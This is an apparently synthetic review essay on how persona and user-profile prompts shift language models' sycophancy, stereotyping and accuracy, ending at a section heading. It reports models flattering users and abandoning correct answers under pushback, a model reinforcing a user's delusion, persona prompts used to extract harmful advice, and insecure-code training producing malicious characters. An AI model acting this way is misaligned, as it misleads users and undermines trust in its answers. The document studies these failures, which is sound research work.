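# How persona and role-play prompts affect sycophancy, stereotyping and factual accuracy in language models

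## What persona prompts are and what they can distort

A persona prompt, also called a role prompt, assigns a language model an identity, such as a supportive coach, a physics expert, or a 60-year-old Republican. A user profile describes the person the model is talking to. People write both mainly to get answers that suit an occasion or a reader, but either can also change how readily the model agrees with someone, how closely it follows a stereotype, and whether its facts are right.

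A user might ask a model, "Will stricter air-quality rules cost our town factory jobs?" The model might answer with an estimate of job losses, some figures on health, and a remark about uncertainty. A developer can put a persona before the question, such as "You are a 60-year-old Republican", or a profile of the user, such as "You are talking to a 60-year-old Republican". Neither changes the evidence about air-quality rules. With the persona, the model may argue against the rules, roughly as instructed, though it may do so more uniformly than real Republicans of that age would. With the profile, nobody has asked for a point of view, but the model may still lean towards the view it associates with the label, drop the health figures, or give a different number for the jobs.

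### The model, its instructions and its training

A large language model is a program that uses patterns in a very large body of text to compute how a given text is likely to continue. It writes an answer one small piece at a time, and each piece depends on all the text so far, so a single line about a coach or a Republican can affect the answer. In a chat product, the user's message is only the last part of that text. Before it comes the system prompt, which contains instructions, usually written by the developer, that apply to the whole conversation. Most personas are set there. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) describes system prompts as having layers. The company that trained the model writes the first layer, and a firm that builds an app adds its own, such as "provide healthy recipes". Both take precedence over the user's message. Users normally see neither layer,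 so someone who finds a chatbot strangely agreeable cannot check whether a developer told it to be supportive.

Predicting text does not make a model a useful assistant, so companies train it further. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company does this. It fine-tunes the model on examples of ideal answers, then has the model write its own answers and scores them. Each update makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Part of the score commonly comes from human feedback. People compare two answers and mark the one they prefer, and a second model, called the preference model, learns to predict their choices so that it can score new answers without them. People's approval of an answer usually matches its truth, and much of the research on sycophancy starts from the cases where it doesn't.

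### Why people assign personas

The most obvious reason to give a model a persona is to set its tone. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, the company's current guide for developers, recommends a role as a way to focus the model's "behavior and tone" and gives the example of a coding assistant specializing in Python. OpenAI's *Shaping your agent’s personality* recommends the same technique for controlling tone, style and level of detail. ChatGPT users can pick a personality such as Friendly from a menu, and OpenAI tells them that if they ask for code under Friendly, they will still get clear, functional code without the chatty manner. OpenAI is assuming that a persona can change a response's tone without changing its substance, which may often be true but needs to be tested.

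Some people use persona prompts to get a character to talk to, often for company. *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2023) also lists uses in games, teaching and mental health. Others want expertise. In an earlier version of its guide, Anthropic promised "enhanced accuracy" from role prompts in fields such as legal analysis. Its current advice on roles mentions only behavior and tone, and whether an expert role improves answers is disputed. Researchers also use personas to simulate people, such as survey respondents. The persona is then the entity whose views they want to reproduce (*Personalization of Large Language Models*, 2024). Slight stereotyping matters more in a simulated respondent than in a coach, because it makes the survey data inaccurate.

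### Who the model is, and who is asking

Tseng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs*, divide the literature into role-playing, where the persona belongs to the model, and personalization, where it belongs to the user. Most experiments study only one of these. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) tests 13 models on 275 assigned characters but does not vary the user. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, vary what 14 models receive about the user and give the models no character to play. Neumann and colleagues remarked in 2025 that prompts describing the audience remained understudied.

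The few studies that test both designs give a mixed picture of whether results from one hold for the other. In *GermanPartiesQA*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2024) gave six commercial models statements from a German voting-advice questionnaire, introduced with either "I am [politician]" or "You are [politician]". They expected the models to adopt the politician's views fully with the second wording and only partly with the first, but found no notable difference. When the prompt introduced the user as Friedrich Merz of the center-right CDU, for example, a model's agreement with his party's positions rose by 8.7 percentage points. This is a counterexample to a sharp split between the designs, though the study's setup made such a result somewhat more likely. The models could answer only "agree", "disagree" or "neutral", and each prompt named a well-known politician and their party, which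 left little doubt about which view went with the name.

Zheng and colleagues tested language models on 2,410 factual multiple-choice questions, using 162 roles. They compared prompts with no role, prompts that gave the model a role ("You are a/an [role]") and prompts that gave its audience a role ("You are talking to a/an [role]"). Models were significantly more accurate when the Prompt gave the role to the audience rather than to the model, but the difference was small.

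*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence against assuming that a persona which changes a model's answers also changes its sycophancy. The researchers gave five models a left-wing, centrist or right-wing persona, and separately varied whether the prompt contained the user's political identity, the user's opinion, both or neither. Three other language models scored each answer from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right). The assigned persona accounted for roughly 11 to 25% of the variation in these scores, but role-play accounted for at most 1.3% of the variation in how far a user's identity or opinion moved an answer from its starting point. So a developer who assigns a firmly conservative persona and gets firmly conservative answers has learned almost nothing about whether a progressive user can shift those answers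 to the left. The scoring is rough (in a check on 100 answers, the automatic ratings correlated only moderately with human ones, at 0.63), but the contrast is large enough to hold up despite considerable scoring error.

The same profile can have different effects depending on where it is placed. Neumann and colleagues moved demographic information between the system prompt and the user's message, and in all six models they tested, placing it in the system prompt produced more biased descriptions of demographic groups. Commercial products also combine personas with other information. In ChatGPT, according to OpenAI, the chosen personality operates alongside saved memories and the user's standing instructions. An experiment that varies one of these factors at a time is easier to interpret but less representative of how such products work.

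### Sycophancy, and where research on it began

Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering a user when the facts or the situation do not warrant it. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, have a stark example. They asked Google's Flan-PaLM models about false sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446, and all but the smallest model rejected them nearly every time. Then they added a user who introduced himself as a professor of mathematics and endorsed the sum. The models tended to switch and agree with him. (The prompt supplied an identity and an opinion together, so it cannot show which of them did the work.)

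The term "sycophancy" goes back to Ajeya Cotra, who in 2021 raised the possibility that training on human approval would produce answers that please the raters but are flawed. In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic found that larger models more often repeated a user's own views back, and that training on human feedback did not reduce this tendency and sometimes strengthened it. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found sycophancy in five assistants across four kinds of task. Assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it, and repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest rice producer of 2020, but when the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" it apologized and named India. Anthropic's Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions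 when challenged in this way. The models in this early research are long out of date.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for the cause of sycophancy in 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared for Anthropic. Matching the user's views and being truthful were both among the best predictors of which answer people preferred, other things being equal. For some years, the usual explanation was that raters like agreement and training passes this preference on to models. That seemed to fit what happened in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their impulses. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. Its early assessment was that a new reward signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, had probably contributed by weakening the signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

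More recent evidence is mixed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded how agreeable the answers were in three large sets of human comparisons. People preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one set, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. Equally agreeable answers were the most common case, or close to it, and the margin was often largest where the user was right. Where a user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, voters on the open website Chatbot Arena favored the more validating answer by 23.4 points, while annotators recruited across five countries leaned slightly against it. Who gives the feedback and what they think they are judging seem to matter a lot. However, the researchers examined only the labels and did not train a model on them, so their audit doesn't show how much a weak preference in the data can grow during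 training.

### When agreement is warranted

Suppose a user writes, "My manager corrected me in front of the team and I felt humiliated. I'd rather get criticism in private." A model that accepts this is not being sycophantic, because the user is only reporting an experience and a preference. If the user adds, "So she is obviously trying to get me fired", the model should not simply agree, because nothing in the message supports that conclusion. A model playing a supportive coach could be equally kind in both replies.

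Bhattacharjee and colleagues build this distinction into their measure by counting only inappropriate agreement, where the model validates a claim, preference or self-assessment that called for correction, qualification or resistance. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) similarly does not count warmth, politeness or genuine agreement as sycophancy on their own. It also recognizes that a model can be sycophantic without saying anything false, by giving up its independent judgment. Other measures are blunter. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, users state an opinion and ask "Don't you agree?", and every agreement counts as sycophantic, whether or not the opinion was reasonable. This works for comparing personas on the same prompts, but the resulting rates measure something different from rates of inappropriate agreement. Terminology also varies. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*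 (2025) cites two researchers who replaced "sycophancy" with "agreeableness bias" between the August and October versions of one paper. Batzner and colleagues found that their models drifted towards each politician's party, but thought "personalization" was a better word for this because there was no correct answer for the models to abandon.

### Stereotypes and facts

Stereotype amplification occurs when group membership affects a model's answers more than it affects real people's answers. Suppose 70 of every 100 older Republicans oppose a rule and 30 support it. A model that plays such a person 100 times and opposes the rule every time reflects the majority view but leaves out the minority view. Researchers can measure this as over-determination, meaning that demographics explain more of the variation in the model's answers than in human answers. Amplification can also happen when the demographic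 label describes the user instead of the persona. Fu and colleagues point out that a guess about a group's politics may be statistically sound and still fail to account for the individual who is asking.

Factual accuracy is the share of answers that are correct. Factual consistency is how reliably a model gives the same facts in response to the same question when only the persona or the profile changes. If a model answered 80 of 100 questions correctly under each of two personas but missed a different 20 each time, its accuracy would be the same, but two users could get contradictory answers.

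A wrong answer can be appropriate when a model is playing a persona. A model playing a medieval peasant, for example, should blame the plague on bad air. Showing knowledge that does not fit the character would be a failure, which *Personalization of Large Language Models* includes under "character hallucination". Wrong answers become a problem when the reader wants medical information, or when nothing in the role justifies the ignorance. *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2024) quotes a case from earlier work in which a model playing a physically disabled person declined to do mathematics because of the disability. This abstention came from a stereotype, since nothing in the prompt implied that the person could not do mathematics. *Principled Personas* (2025) offers the useful standard that a persona's relevant attributes should affect performance and its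 irrelevant ones should not. In its experiments, irrelevant details such as a name or a color frequently lowered performance, even in the largest models.

### Why the baseline matters

The natural baseline for judging whether a persona made answers worse is the same model on the same questions with no persona or profile. Some studies, such as *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, use a generic assistant instead, but "You are a helpful assistant" is itself a mild persona. Luz de Araujo and Roth used both baselines. They also tested 29 paraphrases of "helpful assistant", because models react to small changes in wording even when the meaning stays the same. Scores for the paraphrases mostly stayed close to the no-persona score, while scores for 162 other personas varied more. Without the paraphrases, wording alone could have explained all of that variation. A study that only ranks personas against each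 other can show that they differ, but not whether the worst one did harm or the best one helped.

A model's starting rate of inappropriate agreement matters too. Without any profile, the rate ranged from 0.18% to 47.88% of answers across the 14 models that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested. An increase of 5 percentage points would multiply the lowest rate nearly thirtyfold and raise the highest by about a tenth.

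The baseline for political opinions is not neutral. The six models in Batzner and colleagues' study leaned towards left-wing and green parties even when the prompt mentioned no politician, so a persona that moved them to the right may have brought them nearer the middle of the electorate. For stereotype amplification, a run without a persona is the wrong comparison, because the model is supposed to answer differently when it plays a 60-year-old Republican. Researchers can tell whether it exaggerates only by comparing its answers with those of actual 60-year-old Republicans.

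## How a persona instruction changes a model's answers

Without a persona, a model computes p(answer | question), the probability of each possible answer given the question. If a developer puts "You are a supportive coach" before the question, the model computes p(answer | persona, question). The persona changes the text that the model continues, but not the model's parameters, which are the numbers set by training, or what it has stored about the world. The probabilities shift because, in the training data, what follows a line about a supportive coach tends to differ from what follows a bare question.

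### A mixture of speakers

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argued that a model trained on many people's writing can infer properties of whoever probably wrote the text so far, and that these inferences shape what it generates next. Choi and Li (2024), in *PICLe*, put a similar idea into a formula that treats the model as a mixture of speakers:

p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(answer | speaker, prompt) × p(speaker | prompt)

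The sum runs over all the speakers the model can imitate. The last term is a speaker's weight, which is the probability that this speaker is the one talking. On this account, a persona prompt works mainly by changing the weights.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a model can imitate only two speakers, and the user has just made a false claim. The agreeable speaker endorses such claims 60% of the time and the careful speaker 10%. Without a persona, their weights are 20% and 80%, so the model endorses the claim with probability 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.20. The coach persona changes the weights to 70% and 30%, which raises the probability to 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.45. The probability more than doubles, even though the two speakers and the model's knowledge are unchanged.

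The odds of the agreeable speaker rose from 1:4 to 7:3. By Bayes' rule, the coach line must therefore be about nine times as likely to accompany an agreeable speaker's words as a careful one's. In the toy model, reweighting alone cannot raise endorsement above 60%, so a higher rate would mean that the persona had also changed what the speakers say.

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) treats a language model as a mixture of a well-behaved and an ill-behaved component, and proves that prompts can shift the weights between them. How far a particular prompt shifts them has to be measured. Choi and Li asked a Llama 2 chat model whether it would say various statements, and checked its answers against 99 target personas. With no persona in the prompt, the answers matched the target 65.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Telling the model to assume the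 named persona lowered this to 53.9%. Adding a one-sentence description of the persona raised it to 74.9%, and giving three well-chosen example statements instead raised it to 88.1%. Llama 2 is an old model, but the result suggests that naming a persona may not be enough to make a model answer as that persona.

The formula has a weakness as an explanation, because almost any model's output can be written as a mixture of something. It needs independent evidence that the speakers correspond to anything real in the model. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) collects some. It proposes that a model learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. This would explain why training a model to write insecure code can lead it to express a desire to harm people. Someone who slips vulnerabilities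 into code is more likely than most to be malicious, so the training makes malicious characters more probable. If the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, the model does not become more broadly malicious, presumably because writing such code is then no longer evidence of bad character.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete this account is. They also point out that a character's mistake can have more than one source. If a character says that water boils at 50°C, the author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not have known the right temperature. A model's wrong answer under a persona is ambiguous in the same way.

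### Four routes to a worse answer

Suppose a user tells a model playing a supportive coach, "I'm sure antibiotics will clear up my cold", and the model agrees. At least four mechanisms could explain its agreement.

A model told to answer as a coach might be imitating the beliefs it associates with coaches. If so, its errors should depend on the persona. As a coach, it would be unreliable on antibiotics but accurate on stretching, and it would make the same errors about antibiotics even if the user asked neutrally. As a pharmacist, it would answer the antibiotics questions correctly.

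The model might instead be following a trait stated in the prompt, treating "supportive" as an instruction to agree. In that case, it should agree both with this user and with one who is sure that antibiotics do nothing for colds, while its answers to neutral questions should stay as accurate as before.

A third possibility is that the prompt gives the model information about its audience, since people who talk to a supportive coach probably want encouragement. If so, giving the model that information about the user without a persona should produce the same change.

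Finally, staying in character might make a model worse at recalling facts. If so, any persona would reduce accuracy somewhat, even an irrelevant or flattering one, and the errors would be unrelated to the character.

These routes can operate together, and any of them could explain the coach's bad answer. Researchers can test some of their differing predictions by varying the prompt. For example, Fu and colleagues found that assigning a model a political persona hardly altered how far users could sway it, which suggests that persona and audience act largely separately. But to find out what happens between prompt and answer, researchers have to intervene inside the model.

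### Following one word through a model

A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it updates layer by layer. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers transform the information at each position. In activation patching, researchers copy some of the activations from one run of the model into another and check whether the answer changes.

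Poonia and Jain (2025), in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, applied activation patching mainly to Llama 3.2 1B, a model with about a billion parameters. They assigned it 16 student identities, such as "Asian student", "white student" and "good student", using prompts that differed by a single word, and gave it about 14,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects. For ten pairs of identities, they selected the questions that the model answered correctly under one identity and wrongly under the other. They reran the prompt that had led to the wrong answer, replaced one layer's activations with those from the correct run, and measured how much the correct option gained relative to the other three. Because only the identity word differed, a layer whose replacement helped must have carried information about the identity.

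MLP layers 1 to 3 and attention layers 9 to 11 stood out. In the first MLP layer, replacing the activations at the identity word alone worked almost as well as replacing them everywhere. The early MLP layers had no direct effect on the output, so their influence had to pass through later layers. Poonia and Jain conclude that the early layers build a representation of the identity, which the middle attention layers then use to shape the answer. Swapping activations between "good" and "sharp" had noticeably less effect, as expected if these layers respond to the word's meaning.

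The answers themselves changed very little. Students with negative descriptions did worse than students with positive ones, but the probability of the correct answer differed by only 0.27 percentage points on average. This difference is statistically clear because there were so many questions, but it would hardly matter to a user. Racial and color identities showed no consistent pattern. Since the average effect was so small, the answers that flipped were probably on questions where the top options were already nearly tied.

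The study therefore gives causal evidence about where a persona word acts in a small model. The difference between good and bad students is hard to attribute to interference, because the prompts were equally long. The study does not show that the model represents what a bad student believes, because a general association between "bad" and wrong answers would produce the same result. The claim that the model imitates specific beliefs is still an inference from its behavior.

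### How researchers find and test a trait direction

Another approach looks for a trait as a whole. A list of several thousand numbers is a point in a space with several thousand dimensions, and a trait may correspond to a direction in that space. In 2025 Chen, Arditi and colleagues, including Anthropic's Jack Lindsey, introduced a way to find such directions automatically and called them persona vectors. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the method. Researchers start with a plain description of a trait and use it to produce two contrasting groups of responses, one that shows the trait and one that does not. They average the activations in each group and subtract:

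v = mean activations with the trait − mean activations without it

This shows only that the direction is correlated with the trait. To test whether it causes the behavior, researchers keep the prompt the same and add a multiple of v to the activations while the model is writing, so that h becomes h + αv. If answers become more sycophantic when α is positive and less so when it is negative, the direction has a causal effect on sycophancy.

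Chen and colleagues found directions in a model's activations for sycophancy, "evil" and a tendency to make things up, and adding these directions induced the corresponding behavior. Marks and colleagues report that system prompts and examples in the conversation also raise or lower activity along these directions. Together, these findings give good support to the stated-disposition route, because they link the prompt to the behavior through a change inside the model. A better test would be to keep the persona prompt, block that change, and see whether the behavior goes away.

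### The assistant axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind in *The Assistant Axis*, though for harmful answers rather than sycophancy. They started with three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and 275 roles ranging from consultant to ghost. For each role, each model answered 240 questions under five different prompts, giving 1,200 answers. The researchers used another model to filter out answers that did not express the role, then averaged the activations over the remaining answers to get a vector for each role.

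The main difference among the role vectors was almost the same in all three models, with reviewers, evaluators and consultants at one end and bards, ghosts and tricksters at the other. The default assistant was close to the reviewers' end. Lu and colleagues defined the assistant axis as the default assistant's average activations minus the average of the role vectors.

Steering along this axis showed that an everyday persona often gives the assistant a job without replacing it. Qwen in the role of a debugger still said it was Qwen, a large language model, when asked its name. When steered away from the assistant end of the axis, it called itself "Alex Carter", a developer with over a decade of experience. The toy example, in which either one speaker or the other is talking, is too simple for cases where the assistant takes on a role but keeps its identity.

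Lu and colleagues then turned to prompts that assign a persona in order to extract harmful advice. These produced harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same questions without the persona. The researchers kept the prompts but limited how far the activations could move from the assistant end, a method they call activation capping:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

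Here ⟨h, v⟩ is the model's position along the axis and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5 and the position is 3, the formula adds 2 units of v to raise the position to 5. If the position is already 6, the formula changes nothing. In Qwen and Llama, capping several layers at once reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability. The persona text was still there, so much of its effect must have depended on movement along this axis. Some harmful answers remained, so the axis does not explain the whole effect.

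Lu and colleagues offer case studies of sycophancy. In one simulated conversation, a user became convinced that Qwen was conscious and mentioned that family members were worried. Qwen replied, "You're not losing touch with reality." With capping, it hedged and did not reinforce the belief. The model had drifted along the axis during the conversation, without a persona prompt. The example is suggestive, but it is a single constructed conversation.

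The assistant end of the axis is also associated with agreeableness. Lu and colleagues also steered base models, which have had no training as assistants, towards that end. These models increasingly described themselves as friendly, kind or helpful, and said they worked as therapists or consultants. Moving a model back towards its default may stop it from playing an extremist, but the default can also be sycophantic.

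### Skeptics and peacekeepers

Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, used Lu and colleagues' role vectors to test sycophancy. They gave Gemma and Qwen 300 philosophy questions in which the user stated an opinion and the model chose between two answers. Without steering, Gemma chose the user's answer 59.7% of the time and Qwen 84%. Steering towards Skeptic, Devil's Advocate or Judge reduced the preference for the user's answer in both models. On average, these roles reduced it 68% as much in Gemma, and 98% as much in Qwen, as steering with a direction built from sycophantic and honest answers. In a small check, Qwen was still correct on all 16 factual claims when steered towards Skeptic or Judge, so these roles had not made it contradict everything.

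Agreeable roles did not reliably increase agreement, contrary to what the toy example would suggest. Steering Gemma towards Peacekeeper, Pacifist or Collaborator increased its agreement only slightly and inconsistently. Qwen gave no clear test, partly because it already sided with the user so often. Skeptical roles reduced Qwen's sycophancy, but random directions of the same strength did too, though by less on average, so some of the effect may come from disturbing the model in any direction. Random directions barely affected Gemma, so its results are better evidence that a role's direction can itself reduce agreement.

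### Three ways of giving in

A persona can be agreeable for different reasons, and Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, asked whether a model represents these reasons differently. They wrote three agreeable persona templates for Gemma 2 9B: a warm person who wants harmony, a charming person who flatters to gain approval, and an anxious person who yields to avoid conflict. A fourth template, describing someone balanced and honest, served as the baseline. The model reacted to 948 situations under each template. In one, a respected doctor praises a patient who has unspoken concerns about her treatment. All three agreeable characters thanked the doctor and did not mention the concerns, while the baseline character thanked him and raised her questions.

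The activations depended almost entirely on the situation, so Jain and colleagues subtracted each situation's baseline run to isolate what the persona had added. The remaining differences separated the three personas perfectly. The personas' written answers were harder to tell apart. A model that read only the text and chose among five personas, including a strongly anti-sycophantic one, was right 57.8% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. It identified the anxious persona only 18.7% of the time.

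Three different system prompts are bound to leave different traces inside the model, so perfect separation is unsurprising. Jain and colleagues therefore removed the personas and used only the situations to create pressure. They could still separate the three modes with 96.7% accuracy at the layer where the original separation was clearest. This is stronger evidence, but they acknowledge that the result may reflect regularities in the wording of the situations.

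Their interventions are more informative. For each persona, they identified the eight main directions in which the model's activations differed from the baseline, then added the difference along those directions to baseline runs. This recovered 98% of the change in behavior for the flatterer, 86% for the harmony-seeker and 40% for the anxious character. However, removing such directions from runs with the persona disrupted the output less than 7% as much as knocking out the whole layer would. The directions are therefore enough to produce much of the behavior, but the model can also produce it without them. Deleting one direction might do little to reduce sycophancy.

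The templates explicitly describe a character who softens or shifts positions to please others, and the model speaks as that character, not as an assistant answering its own user. The study supports the idea that models turn a stated disposition into an internal state that shapes their answers, but it is weaker evidence about a coach persona whose prompt never mentions agreement. It also covers only one model.

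Giving in to a real user may work differently from acting out a character who gives in. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) used no personas and challenged two models' answers to trivia questions. The models, which had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one 41.8% and 43.1% of the time. The researchers then looked for a direction that would predict, before the model replied, whether it would give in. In a pilot, one direction seemed to work, scoring 0.81, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On questions that hadn't been used to find it, the score fell to 0.53. With more data, the best scores were 0.58 and 0.55, although the same method detected perfectly whether a challenge was present. Larger models might be different, but the drop from 0.81 to 0.53 is a good reason to distrust any direction that researchers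 have tested only on the examples they used to find it.

### What the model infers about its audience

To support the audience route, researchers need to show that a model represents its user and that this representation changes its answers. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) trained probes, simple classifiers that read activations, to recover a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a conversation. The best probes reached accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. But *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) found that a classifier could reach 0.91 to 0.98 without a language model, using only the wording of the user's messages. The probes may have been detecting that wording, so their accuracy does not establish that the model represents its user.

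Interventions avoid this objection. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters multiple-choice questions about the user in a conversation, such as the user's education or intentions. They compressed the relevant activations into 128 numbers and inserted these into a copy of the model that had not seen the conversation, training the compression until the copy gave the same answers as the original. Changing these numbers changed the model's answers about the user. In Llama 3.1 8B, it flipped 78% of the answers about the targeted attribute, compared with 13% for random changes of the same size. It also flipped 37% of the answers about other attributes, so the method is not very precise.

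The changes also affected answers that were not about the user, such as a film recommendation and the protagonist of a story. Changing the intent that the model attributed to the user also changed how readily it refused the same harmful request. This is causal evidence that an inferred audience affects a model's output. It is plausible that the inferred audience also affects sycophancy, but this is still an extrapolation, because refusing a dangerous request is different from endorsing a false opinion.

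Holmov and colleagues also found that a model may represent a stated user profile differently from one it infers. Probes they trained on explicit descriptions of users scored 0.98 or 0.99 out of 1 on such descriptions but only about 0.4 on natural conversations. Experiments in which the user says "I am a 60-year-old Republican" may therefore poorly predict how the model responds when it guesses this from the way someone writes.

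### Interference with recall

The interference route has the least evidence. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, suggest that expert personas may have lowered MMLU scores by activating an instruction-following mode at the expense of factual recall. Consistent with this, longer persona prompts lowered accuracy more, and models with more training in following system prompts tended to lose more accuracy. But longer prompts also describe the character in more detail, so these results do not distinguish interference from imitation.

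Other behavioral evidence is mixed. Interference would explain why irrelevant names and colors lowered performance in *Principled Personas*, but Luz de Araujo and Roth's comparison with paraphrases of "helpful assistant" suggests that a persona's content also matters. Researchers could use activation patching to help settle the question. They could run a model with an expert persona and with neutral text of the same length, find the questions that only the persona run gets wrong, and see which activations restore the correct answer. The losses are real, but interference remains a conjecture about their mechanism until someone traces a lost fact in this way.

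## Personality traits in the prompt and agreement with the user

Many persona prompts describe a temperament along with a job, such as a coach who is warm, patient and cooperative. Psychologists often describe temperament with the Big Five traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to worry). Agreeable people are trusting, cooperative and averse to conflict, so a model playing an agreeable character might side with its user more often. Kelkar and colleagues found little sign of this when they steered models' activations towards agreeable roles. But most developers can only change the prompt, and prompting may work differently from steering.

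### Agreeable characters and their users' opinions

*Too Nice to Tell the Truth* covers 13 open models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters. The researchers wrote short descriptions of 275 personas, including a private equity partner who strips the assets of struggling manufacturers, a monk who prays for the relief of the world's suffering, and a therapist who works with victims of domestic abuse. None of the published examples mentions agreeing with anyone, so any extra agreement must come from what the model associates with such a person.

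The researchers measured agreeableness by having each model rate each character from 1 to 5 on 40 questionnaire statements, ten each on trust, altruism, cooperation and sympathy. Half the statements were worded so that a high rating meant low agreeableness, which guards against a model that gives high ratings to everything. The researchers reversed the ratings for those statements and rescaled the result to run from 0 to 1. Because each model supplied its own ratings, the same character, such as a monk, could score as more agreeable with one model than with another.

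Each model then played each character and responded to 4,950 opinions, 150 on each of 33 topics, including diet, immigration policy and revenge. In a typical prompt, the user says that schools should abolish grades and asks whether the model agrees. The model had to begin its reply with "agree", "disagree" or a partial version of either. A program scored agreement as 1, disagreement as 0 and both partial answers as 0.5. A character's sycophancy rate was its average score. For the baseline, the model answered the same prompts as a generic assistant.

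In nine of the 13 models, more agreeable characters had higher sycophancy rates. The correlation, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one, ranged from 0.22 in MiniCPM4 8B to 0.87 in Llama 3.1 8B. A high correlation can occur even when the rates differ by only a few percentage points. In Llama, the more agreeable half of the characters had an average rate of 9.1%, compared with 1.0% for the less agreeable half. Across the nine models, this gap ranged from 2.4 to 8.2 percentage points. Llama's correlation falls to 0.58 when calculated from the characters' ranks, so a minority of characters with unusually high rates probably accounts for some of the 0.87.

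The other four models did not follow the pattern. Qwen 3 0.6B agreed with almost everything, whichever persona it played. Gemma 3 1B and Yi 6B had weak negative correlations. GPT-OSS 20B had a moderate one of −0.48, although the more agreeable half of its personas agreed with the user only 1.5 points less than the other half. The researchers suggest that larger models may resist the effect. But GPT-OSS was the only model above 8 billion parameters, so its result could just as easily come from how OpenAI trained it.

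The abstract gives the largest effect size as 2.33, for SmolLM3 3B. Effect size here is Cohen's d, the gap between the two halves divided by the typical spread within them. The results table gives 0.46 for SmolLM3 3B, and its largest value is 1.28, for OLMo 3 7B. The table's values are consistent with the other statistics in the paper, so 2.33 is probably a mistake.

### The generic assistant agreed more

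In all nine models with a positive correlation, the average character agreed with the user less than the generic assistant did, although the title suggests that a pleasant persona makes a model more sycophantic. Even the more agreeable half of the characters stayed below the assistant's baseline in all nine. The table shows four of these models and two of the exceptions.

| Model | Generic assistant | Less agreeable half | More agreeable half |
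|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36% | 1.0% | 9.1% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 12% | 3.2% | 9.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 46% | 24.6% | 32.8% |
| MiniCPM4 8B | 48% | 39.4% | 41.8% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 39% | 41.0% | 39.5% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 37% | 61.6% | 56.7% |

On these prompts, Llama would probably agree with the user less if a developer replaced its generic assistant with the therapist, and less still with the private equity partner. Only Gemma clearly agreed more when it played a character, and its less agreeable characters agreed slightly more than the others.

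The researchers suggest that a detailed character gives the model something to base its behavior on. This could mean characters come with opinions, whereas a generic assistant has few of its own to set against the user's. The forced format may also matter, since an assistant that would normally discuss both sides has to pick one. The experiment doesn't test either explanation.

To combine a character's shift from the baseline with its agreeableness, the researchers introduce the Trait-Truthfulness Gap:

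TTG = (S_p − S_base) × (1 + A_p)

Here S_p is the character's sycophancy rate, S_base is the baseline rate and A_p is the character's agreeableness score. A positive result means the character agreed more than the generic assistant. The second factor enlarges the shift for agreeable characters. With Gemma's averages, the formula gives (0.59 − 0.37) × (1 + 0.54) = 0.34, which matches the reported value.

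With Llama's averages, the formula gives (0.05 − 0.36) × (1 + 0.46) = −0.45, while the paper reports −0.43. The researchers calculated the gap for each character and then averaged the results. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance of the two factors. For Llama, the covariance is the correlation times the two standard deviations, or about 0.87 × 0.08 × 0.20 = 0.014. This explains most of the difference, and rounding can explain the rest.

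The formula gives odd results when the shift is negative, as it usually was. Suppose two characters both agree 30 percentage points less often than the baseline. If one has an agreeableness score of 0.8 and the other 0.2, their gaps are −0.54 and −0.36. The more agreeable character appears to move further towards truthfulness, although both shifted by the same amount. The plain difference S_p − S_base is easier to interpret.

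The word "truthfulness" is also doubtful here, because a Llama character who rejected every opinion, sensible or foolish, would count as truthful. The paper places characters with a gap above 0.1 in a "zone of deception" and those with a gap below −0.1 in a truthful zone. By this standard, 94.9% of Gemma's characters are deceptive and 99.3% of Llama's are truthful.

### Deference or a character's own view

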